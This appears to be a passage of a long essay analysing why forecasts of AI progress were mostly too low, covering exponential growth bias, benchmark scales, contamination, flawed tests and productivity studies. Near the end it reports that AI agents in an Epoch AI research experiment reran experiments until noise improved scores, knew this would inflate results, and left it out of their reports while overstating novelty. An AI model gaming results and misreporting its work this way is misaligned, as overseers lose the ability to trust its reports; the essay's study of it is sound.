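The superforecasters' $90 billion forecast has not become a comparable story. A famous person's forecast is easier to retell than a panel's median because it comes with a name, a date and a quotable sentence. An overestimate is also shown to be wrong on a known day, such as when the deadline for replacing radiologists passes and they are still at work. People who expected too little rarely have to explain themselves, because the technology seems ordinary by the time it arrives.

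If people remember overestimates more often than underestimates, they can come to believe that most forecasts were too high when most were too low. Suppose that 70 of 100 forecasts were too low and 30 were too high. If people remember half of the overestimates but only a tenth of the underestimates, they remember 15 overestimates and seven underestimates, so about two-thirds of the forecasts they recall were too high.

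AI Forecast Ledger illustrates the problem, because its editors choose "the loudest public predictions". By September 2026 only one of its five settled predictions had come true, the one that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This record could mislead a reader into concluding that AI forecasts are usually hype, because the settled predictions had deadlines of 2021 or 2025, which makes them some of the most aggressive on the list, and six others are still open. The list also omits cautious forecasts that proved too low, such as the AI researchers' forecast of 2054 for a famous mathematics problem.

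Some low forecasts do become famous. Gary Marcus called Eric Schmidt's prediction that AI would soon make mathematical discoveries "pure fantasy". Like Hinton's remark, the phrase is short and comes from a named person. People may therefore remember quotable forecasts more than high ones, although those who make bold public predictions tend to predict large changes. Researchers could test this by taking every forecast from a tournament, along with public predictions from the same years, and asking people which ones they recall and how each turned out. If people recalled high and low misses equally often after accounting for fame, selective memory would not explain AI's reputation for hype.

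## Is invisibility the reason the forecasts were low?

Forecasters could have underestimated AI even if they had seen every gain as it happened. People often misjudge how quickly repeated doubling adds up, and they may expect any unusually fast trend to slow down. Superforecasters earn their records on elections and wars, where predicting little change is usually right. People who remember the promises about self-driving cars also have reason to doubt new ones about AI. AI companies may also train their models for the same tests that people are forecasting, which could raise scores faster than the models' general ability.

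If poor visibility is the main cause of the low forecasts, forecasts should improve as people get closer to AI companies and when they know the best current score, and nobody should badly underestimate publicly reported numbers. Yet the AI Digest group underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half, although newspapers reported it regularly. An out-of-date starting figure explains only about half of that error.

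### People close to AI companies also guessed too low

In Todd's review, forecasters closer to the AI companies made smaller errors. But people who expect fast progress are more likely to join an AI company, and they would have looked well informed when progress was fast, whether or not they could see more than outsiders.

The public's errors may also come from being poor at forecasting in general. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included a comparison group of educated members of the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the comparison group scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. The questions covered nuclear weapons and the price of hydrogen as well as AI. People who forecast most things badly will probably forecast AI badly too, even if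 they have used the latest models.

Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. The LEAP panel rated how important AI would be by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The public started lowest and moved least, as one would expect of people who see little of the progress, but nobody will know until 2040 which group was most accurate.

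Close observers have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Cotra works with the data behind METR's time horizons, and her January 2026 forecast looked too low within two months. The "again" in the title of her post refers to earlier underestimates.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, first expected too much progress and then too little. Its *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, partly because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed plausible. A later post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both been well above expectations, and that Opus 4.6 had then exceeded the raised expectations too. The second surprise matters more than the first, because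 a forecaster who had fully adjusted to the first should have been as likely to be disappointed by the next model as to be impressed again.

### What a current score can fix

The AI Digest survey came close to testing whether seeing a current score helps forecasters, because OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering. After the announcement, the median forecast for FrontierMath rose from well below the eventual result to slightly above it. Respondents were not randomly assigned to answer before or after the announcement, but the change in the forecast was several times larger than the error that remained.

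Epoch AI noticed that some participants still based their reasoning on a score of 55% on SWE-Bench Verified, the record before o3 scored 71.7%. The organisers updated the reference scores only several weeks after opening the survey.

The LEAP panel also had a current score, and its forecast was still low. The Forecasting Research Institute gave panellists a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success, and METR published a new figure of 3.1 hours 18 days after the survey opened. METR had to test the better model before publishing, so the model must already have existed for at least some of those days. To that extent, a hidden gain explains the panel's low forecast.

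A rough calculation shows how much of the error the old score could explain. The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year implied a doubling time of 7.1 months. Had the experts started from 3.1 hours on May 8 and kept the same doubling time, their forecast for the end of the year would have been

3.1 hours × 2^(7.8/7.1) ≈ 6.6 hours

If the true doubling time is 3.6 months, METR's latest figure for the 50% horizon, that horizon would reach about 14 hours by the end of the year. The experts' forecast would then be too low by a factor of four. The old starting point would explain a factor of two, and the slow growth rate in the forecast would explain the other. METR may not be able to measure a horizon that long, so the final figure could differ a good deal. Still, the split between the two causes is similar to the one in the AI Digest group's revenue forecast.

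Panellists who knew the same score also disagreed widely about future scores. On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), the median expert expected a best score of 33% by the end of 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%. Across all of LEAP's questions, Tetlock and Karger attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. People who disagree this much about the same facts must be reasoning differently about them.

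### People draw straight lines through curves

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that multiplies by a constant factor in each period. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people rising series of numbers and graphs and asked them to estimate later values. Often two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct one. The error was larger for faster growth, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities reduced it.

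People can easily make such an error by adding instead of multiplying. Suppose a quantity has gone from 1 to 2 to 4. Someone who keeps adding the latest increase of 2 will expect it to reach 14 after five more steps, but it will reach 128 if it keeps doubling.

Later research gave more reason to think people can be taught to avoid the mistake. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that Americans saw the early spread of the virus as roughly linear. When told about the bias, people made better estimates and became more willing to support restrictions.

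*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people not understanding exponential growth, but does not test the idea. It also projects that AI will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030, based on a trend in which task length doubles every seven months. A task that takes 5,000 times as long is not necessarily 5,000 times as hard, and the paper acknowledges that the trend may not apply to real work.

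LEAP's answers allow a better test. Panellists forecast the 80% time horizon for the end of 2026 and the year it would reach eight hours. The table extends each group's short-term forecast in two ways. In the second column, the horizon keeps doubling at the rate the group expected for 2026. In the third, it rises by the same number of hours each month.

| Group | Eight hours, if the horizon keeps doubling | Eight hours, on a straight line | Group's median answer |
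|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |
| Public | December 2027 | April 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' answer fits a straight line almost exactly, so exponential growth bias could explain it. Experts and the public gave dates later than even a straight line implies. The horizon would have to double about every 34 months to get from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in mid-2030, whereas the experts expected it to double about every seven months during 2026. They must have expected growth to slow sharply, or doubted that anyone would measure it. That doubt is reasonable, because Cotra thinks METR may struggle to write tasks long enough for the next models.

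The programming forecast follows the same pattern. The best models had solved one of the 15 problems when the panel answered. Moving from one in 15 to 14% by the end of 2026 is a gain of 0.82 in log-odds in about a year. Moving from 14% to 33% over the following four years is a gain of 0.28 a year, about a third as fast.

Most experienced forecasters do expect exponential growth. Many AI Digest participants expected revenue to grow two- or threefold a year, and Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours assumed that the 50% horizon would double about every five months. They were right to expect exponential growth, but the rates they assumed were too low.

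### The same rise in percentage points and in log-odds

Todd admits to a related mistake with test scores. He had not fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, and had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. But scores above 50% cannot double, so this comparison fails in the upper half of a test. Measuring gains in log-odds avoids the problem. A rise from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71, and the same gain would take a score of 60% to about 75%.

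FrontierMath shows how much the choice of scale can matter. The best score was 2% before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and it was 40.7% at the end of 2025. Another nine months at the same speed in percentage points would bring it to

40.7 + 0.75 × (40.7 − 2) ≈ 70%

In log-odds, the year's gain runs from −3.89 to −0.38, or 3.52. Three-quarters of that takes the score to

−0.38 + 0.75 × 3.52 ≈ 2.26, or about 91%

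The best score in September 2026 was 94%, so the log-odds rule looks excellent and the percentage-point rule poor. But the log-odds rule looks poor on SWE-Bench Verified, where the best score rose from 4.4% to 71.7% during 2024. The rule gives about 99% for the end of 2025, but the result was 80.9%, a gain in log-odds only about an eighth as large as predicted. Flawed questions don't explain the shortfall, since Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the questions are faulty, and 87% of the problems have been solved by some model at least once.

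The table adds the mathematics test MATH, where results surprised forecasters in 2022, and a second version of the FrontierMath calculation that starts just after o3's announcement.

| Test | Rise in about a year | Continued in percentage points | Continued in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, to mid-2022 | 6.9% to 50.3% | 94% | 93% | 69.6% a year later |
| SWE-Bench Verified, 2024 | 4.4% to 71.7% | 139%, which is impossible | 99% | 80.9% a year later |
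| FrontierMath, from before o3 | 2% to 40.7% | 70% | 91% | 94% nine months later |
| FrontierMath, from after o3 | 24% to 40.7% | 53% | 55% | 94% nine months later |

The two FrontierMath rows describe the same test, with starting points only weeks apart. A forecaster who knew the log-odds rule could have predicted either 55% or 91% depending on the starting point, so that choice mattered more than the choice of scale. Nobody in December 2025 could be sure whether o3's jump was part of the trend or a one-time gain.

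Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* states that the group released a corrected test on June 12, 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The 40.7% score is from the old version and the 94% score is from the new one. A correct solution earns nothing if the listed answer is wrong, so the old scores probably understated what the models could do.

In the extreme case, no system could have scored on any of the faulty problems. The highest possible score on the old test would have been 58%, so the best system's 40.7% would mean that it solved about 70% of the sound problems, and o3's 24% would become 41%. Continuing that rise in log-odds gives about 85% by September 2026, instead of 55%. Some of the errors were probably minor, so the right figure lies between the two. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in the first half of 2026,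 before the correction. That is below the 58% limit, so it is consistent with even the extreme case.

Part of the large rise in FrontierMath scores in 2026 therefore came from repairing the test. The forecasts were still too low. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts, but the score on the faulty version was already above that a year earlier. It is uncertain how far off the forecasts for this test were.

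### Expecting a fast trend to slow down

On MATH and SWE-Bench Verified, gains were enormous one year and smaller the next, so a forecaster who expected a slowdown was right both times. It was sensible to expect another slowdown in 2026, but that forecast was wrong.

Todd says a big reason his own forecasts were low is that progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody knew whether the new speed would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. METR's time horizons illustrate the size of the error this can cause. The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months over the long run, while Redwood Research puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly three and a half months. Over a year, the slow trend multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and the fast one by 10.8. A forecast halfway between them on a log scale multiplies it by 5.9, which is too low by a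 factor of 1.8 if the fast trend continues and too high by the same factor if the slow one returns.

If the two trends were equally likely, a forecast between them was the right one to make, even though it was certain to miss. Nearly everyone hedged between the same two trends. When the fast one continued, most forecasts were too low, so the dozens of misses reflected a single event.

Statisticians working from the same public data have expected a slowdown too. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons. They found that the curve's inflection point, after which growth starts to slow, had already passed, whereas METR had concluded that it must lie far in the future. They also built a model in which basic ability and reasoning ability improve at separate rates, and proved that it also implies an inflection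 point soon. They wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are and did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

Later results went against their curve. An ordinary logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best 50% time horizon was about five hours in January 2026, so if the curve described the horizon itself and had passed its inflection point by then, the ceiling could be no higher than about ten hours. By November the newest models were finishing tasks that take people a working week. Ge and colleagues' warning about fragility still holds, because growth could slow later.

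Invisibility had little to do with the low forecasts. METR publishes its time horizons, so everyone in the dispute could see the same data. It would have helped to know why the trend had sped up, for example whether better training methods would keep producing gains. Company staff knew more about this than anyone else.

### Betting on little change, and discounting hype

*Status-quo bias* is the tendency to expect things to stay as they are more often than they do. Many questions in the 2022 tournament concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which is partly why the typical participant failed to beat a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the recent trend. Experienced forecasters might acquire the bias because people who learn from questions like these learn to expect little change.

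Suppose that only 5% of the questions a forecaster usually meets end in a dramatic change. If the forecaster gives dramatic change a 5% chance on every question, they get an excellent Brier score of about 0.05. If they then move to a field where half of the questions end in dramatic change and still answer 5%, their score becomes 0.45. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25.

But the superforecasters were not cautious about everything. In the same tournament they greatly overestimated carbon capture, and the crowd in the Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned overestimated computing power and research papers. A general preference for the status quo would have produced low forecasts on all of these.

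In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained how he forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, and Mayland assumed that it would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. This forecast shows no sign of status-quo bias. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland thought other panellists were giving too little weight to regulation and to the work of building cars and expanding from city to city.

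Mayland was more optimistic than the panel about mathematics. He gave a 40% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, while experts and superforecasters both gave about 20%. The biggest influence on his answer was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested at the start of 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland had to decide whether to believe a company leader, and described a forecaster's job as being "a bullshit filter". He suspected that other panellists had not seen the remark or had given it less weight.

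Hassabis was nearly right about the timing, though a company other than his got there first. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 20 months after his remark. People who ignore every claim from a company leader would have missed one of the best clues. They would also have ignored Elon Musk's mistaken prediction for 2025, so distrusting such claims is not in itself a mistake.

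Mayland's forecast for 2027 was only 2%, which shows how a low forecast can come from reading the prize rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, accepts a solution only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved before AI, took seven years to go from publication to the institute's announcement. A solution from September 2026 cannot qualify before September 2028, so his 2% will look accurate even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. Mayland suspected that the same rules had lowered the panel's 20% forecast for 2030.

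### Training for the test

AI companies choose which tests to work on. If they focus on a test that people are forecasting, its scores may rise faster than unmeasured skills improve, and forecasters who think in terms of general ability will guess too low.

If unseen work on AI software explained the low forecasts, forecasts for the most popular tests should be the furthest below the results, but this was not true of the AI Digest questions. Forecasters predicted too high a score on SWE-Bench Verified, although Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise it. Their biggest underestimate on a benchmark was for Cybench, which they thought companies would be less eager to advertise.

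A stronger test compares questions that a company has seen with ones it hasn't. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath. Before the June correction, it had access to all 290 private problems in the main set and to the solutions of 237. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53, a gap of about five problems that could be luck. On the hardest tier, it did worse on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 25% of them and 55% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. OpenAI's access may have given the model a small advantage, but not one large enough to explain the rise from 2% to 94%.

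The AI Digest questions about OpenAI's danger ratings support the invisibility explanation, because forecasters did worst on the ability that was hardest to see. They foresaw the higher ratings for cybersecurity and for acting independently, which depend on coding skills that public tests measure, but not the higher rating for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI thinks they missed it mainly because they underestimated how much a chatbot could help non-experts. Few members of the public could have checked this, because companies and governments run most tests of that skill and rarely publish the details. One question is weak evidence, but superforecasters and biology experts made a similar mistake in a separate study that Epoch AI mentions.

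### What a forecaster can do

The easiest correction is to check the date on the current score. In the LEAP survey, a score 18 days out of date led to an error of about a factor of two. Before submitting a number, a forecaster can also look for models that companies have announced but testers have not yet scored, then revisit the forecast when their scores appear.

A recent score shows the current level but not the rate of improvement. The past trend is a good starting point for estimating that rate, since few individuals beat the trend rule in 2022. The forecaster then has to choose a scale. Time horizons and revenue can double many times, so it makes sense to project them by multiplying. A test score cannot pass 100%, so log-odds are safer, with a lower ceiling if the answer key contains errors. It also helps to run the calculation twice, starting once before the latest big jump and once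 after it. When the two results differ as much as 91% and 55%, the range is more useful than either number.

When a score has just risen sharply, a natural range for the next result runs from no change to the same gain again in log-odds. Such ranges would have contained the next result for MATH and SWE-Bench Verified. For FrontierMath, the range would have been 40.7% to 91%, with an upper end slightly below the 94% on the corrected test.

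Most people make their forecast ranges too narrow. In *forecasting ai 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure of, on questions such as how an AI system would rank in a programming contest by 2027. Whatever the answer to that question turns out to be, at most half of the ranges can contain it, even though readers could have answered 0% to 100%. Overconfidence doesn't lower forecasts, but it makes ordinary errors more surprising.

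Forecasts of use and economic effects need their own evidence. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because capability can build up long before regulators, factories and customers are ready for it. Where a measured trend in use exists, it may be a better guide than any test score. According to Tetlock and Karger, the median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level in 2025. That implies growth of nearly 30% a year, close to the pace in the quarterly survey of American workers since late 2024. Applying METR's doubling time to the same question would have AI assisting in all work hours before the end of 2027.

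Unreleased models matter for some questions and not for others. The results in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on October 6, 2026, came from an internal model, so a person who tried only OpenAI's public products would have had no sign of them. If a question counts any system that exists, and companies' private models are L months ahead, the forecast for T months from now is

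today's public time horizon × 2^((T + L)/D)

where D is the doubling time. If the question counts only released models, adding the lead is a mistake. The public trend already includes the delay before release, and a forecaster who adds it again will guess too high.

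## Are the hidden gains as large as test scores suggest?

A gain that few people notice may be smaller than test scores suggest. Models can get better at a test without getting much better at the work it is meant to measure, as a student can by cramming for an exam. In that case, people who see little change at work are judging AI correctly, and specialists who follow test results are overrating it.

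Even if this objection is correct, experts who guessed too low on a set of programming problems were still wrong about the benchmark score. The objection matters when people use scores to predict what AI will do outside the test.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for caution in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a normal technology can still be important. Researchers invent methods such as language models, companies turn them into products such as AI code editors, and people then change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

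Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks measure progress in methods, but that people often mistake this for progress in products. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of bar exam takers. They think this reveals "remarkably little" about whether AI can practise law, because the exam tests knowledge more than practical skills. Social scientists would question the exam's *construct validity*, which is how much evidence a test gives about what it is meant to measure. Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* gives the example of a sudoku race, which is a poor way to find out who is smarter.

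Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that AI has stopped improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers who had come round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that human and organisational change will limit its effects more than capability will.

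They also see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A task is verifiable if a program can check the result, for example by running code. Deciding whether a research question is worth a year's work is open-ended, because no program can check the answer. One reason to expect a gap is that developers can reward a model millions of times for passing an automatic check, while expert judgement is slow and expensive.

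The position combines two claims that have different implications for hidden gains. If workplaces take years to use a real ability, the gains are large and people will underestimate them. If AI is much weaker at open-ended work than its scores suggest, part of the apparent gain does not exist. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI comparable to earlier technologies.

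### Programmers who were slower with AI

In early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR directly tested how useful AI was to 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

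The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with an uncertainty range from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Hands-on experience with AI barely changed these programmers' estimates, so people can overestimate an AI tool they use every day, as well as underestimate one they have never tried.

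Becker and colleagues looked for reasons in surveys and screen recordings. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers knew them so well that AI had little to add. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output. The researchers warned that AI might save a lot of time on new or unfamiliar projects, and that later systems could speed up even these experts.

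METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so both ranges include zero.

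METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put people off.

An invented example shows how this selection hides gains. A programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to eight hours each and the other two to two hours each, so all ten take 68 hours instead of 100, a saving of 32%. If the programmer keeps the two tasks where AI saves the most time out of the experiment, the researchers measure a saving of only 20%. Because of this selection, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it cannot tell by how much.

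### Code that passes the test but not the review

Between those two trials, AI systems set records on SWE-Bench Verified, the test that uses bugs in real software. Epoch AI describes it as mostly simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects. The test counts a fix as correct if the software then passes a set of automatic checks, but maintainers, the people who run a real project, also read the code before accepting it.

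METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written fixes from three of the test's 12 projects without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they accepted only 68% of those. METR adjusted for this by dividing each AI system's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the automatic checks. Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others were untidy or ignored the project's conventions.

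On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score. It also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but that difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the systems that were the best at their release. The study is therefore strong evidence that the score overstated usefulness, but only weak evidence that the gap was widening.

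METR did not conclude that the systems could not produce acceptable work. Each system had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise the code after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems.

A score can also mislead if the model saw the answers in training, which researchers call *contamination*. The problems in SWE-Bench Verified come from public projects that many AI developers train on. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on the test and urged others to do the same. Every leading model it examined, including its own, could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for some tasks. One task required a new setting that the instructions did not mention, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it knew about the setting from later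 release notes.

OpenAI also found errors that pushed scores down. It checked 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 often failed them, and judged 59.4% of them flawed, usually because the checks rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%.

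Scores later passed that limit. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reports 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That leaves about 30 problems unsolved, so the model must have passed at least 50 of the 82 problems that OpenAI counted as flawed. It may have remembered the answers or guessed what the checks required. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, still calls the benchmark "a reliable proxy" for coding ability, because most people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI. That is evidence that the systems are useful to those programmers, but not that a rise from 81% to 94% measures how much more useful the systems became.

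OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew that advice too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passing solutions were probably incomplete, since between 4% and 9% of all tasks had checks too weak to catch incomplete fixes.

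By the same figures, broken tasks account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, even if models failed all of them at the start and passed all of them at the end. At least 27 points therefore came from sound tasks. OpenAI found contamination in this test too, but much less of it.

### When no program can check the answer

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested the open-ended side of the gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days, $3,000 of access to Anthropic's models and extra money for experiments. The original papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

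The agent did all the programming and ran the experiments without help, but the authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It had proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers, but dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. It spent less than half of its budget and stopped hours early. It also asked AI reviewers for comments, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but it mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach.

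Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The agent also used OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that might have held it back. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, nearly all the same failures appeared. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their known views could have influenced the study. They included researchers who disagreed with them and published most of the material for others to check.

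Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion using a task with a measurable goal. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training on text. The target was a method that teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent human paper the agents had never seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

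GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement by a generous count. But its method slowed training, and after allowing for that, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method made no real improvement. Both agents reran almost identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, and wrote in their own notes that this would inflate the results. Their reports barely mentioned the reruns or left them out, and overstated how new the methods were.

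Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training but still fell short of its results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a known idea, not only thinking of one.

Both experiments set a high bar because they compared agents with a human paper whose method had worked, without counting human projects that had tried something similar and failed. An agent that misses that target may still be as productive as an ordinary researcher. But a company that wants AI to run research on its own needs agents that report honestly when an idea fails, and these agents did not.

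Agents do better when they can make many attempts and see a score after each one. Kirgis and colleagues list several tasks of this kind on which AI has beaten human experts, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Even on that task, the company Prime Intellect found that its agents won with techniques similar to published ones, and none invented a fundamentally new method.

### Evidence that the gains are real

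In 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. A model cannot memorise a solution that nobody has written, so contamination cannot explain these results. They show that high scores on mathematics tests reflected a real ability. However, mathematicians and proof-checking software can verify proofs, so the results also fit Kapoor and colleagues' view that AI is strongest where answers can be checked.

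Progress on checkable tasks also seems to be helping AI companies. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR measured the speed-up largely with tasks that have clear answers, so this evidence cannot show whether the gains extend to open-ended work.

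More direct evidence comes from a pilot experiment in November 2026, reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a program for further training of an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone had the same task, participants could not hold tasks back. However, the experiment compared two AI models, so it does not show how much time either one saves over working by hand, and it tested only a task whose results are easy to measure.

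People also report growing gains from AI. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In the 2025 trial, programmers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast (100/80) but were working only 0.84 times as fast (100/119), overstating their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overstated theirs by the same factor, the true speedup would be about 2 times. That is a rough guess, because these were different people and the bias may have changed. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

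Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes that OpenAI accepted into the public code of Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each change without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor's accepted changes would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more without AI. Because the project had accepted all of this code, the result avoids the main weakness of SWE-Bench. The estimates could still be too high if AI writes longer code than necessary. In the 2025 trial, programmers produced 47% more lines per expected hour of work when they could use AI.

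Customers' spending is also evidence that AI is useful. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion. But people will pay to make work easier as well as faster. Some programmers in the 2025 trial said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor afterward even though it had slowed them down. Revenue therefore shows that customers value AI, but not how closely its usefulness follows its test scores.

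Negative studies of AI can also go out of date within months. In METR's first trial, the 16 programmers took 19% longer on average with AI. Ten of them joined the second trial and took about 18% less time with AI, though that figure is uncertain and the ten may have differed from the other six from the start. METR's study of code reviews came out in March 2026, but the newest models it covered were from August and September 2025. By November 2026, the best 50% time horizon was roughly 17 times that of GPT-5, one of those models.

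Judging today's AI by last year's experiment is the same mistake as judging it by an old free chatbot. But newer models do not always overturn a negative result. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which were newer than the models Epoch AI first tested, still could not fully match a published method.

### Telling a delayed gain from an inflated score

When test results rise but work changes little, the AI may have capabilities that have not yet been deployed, or its scores may not transfer to real work. Four checks can help distinguish these cases.

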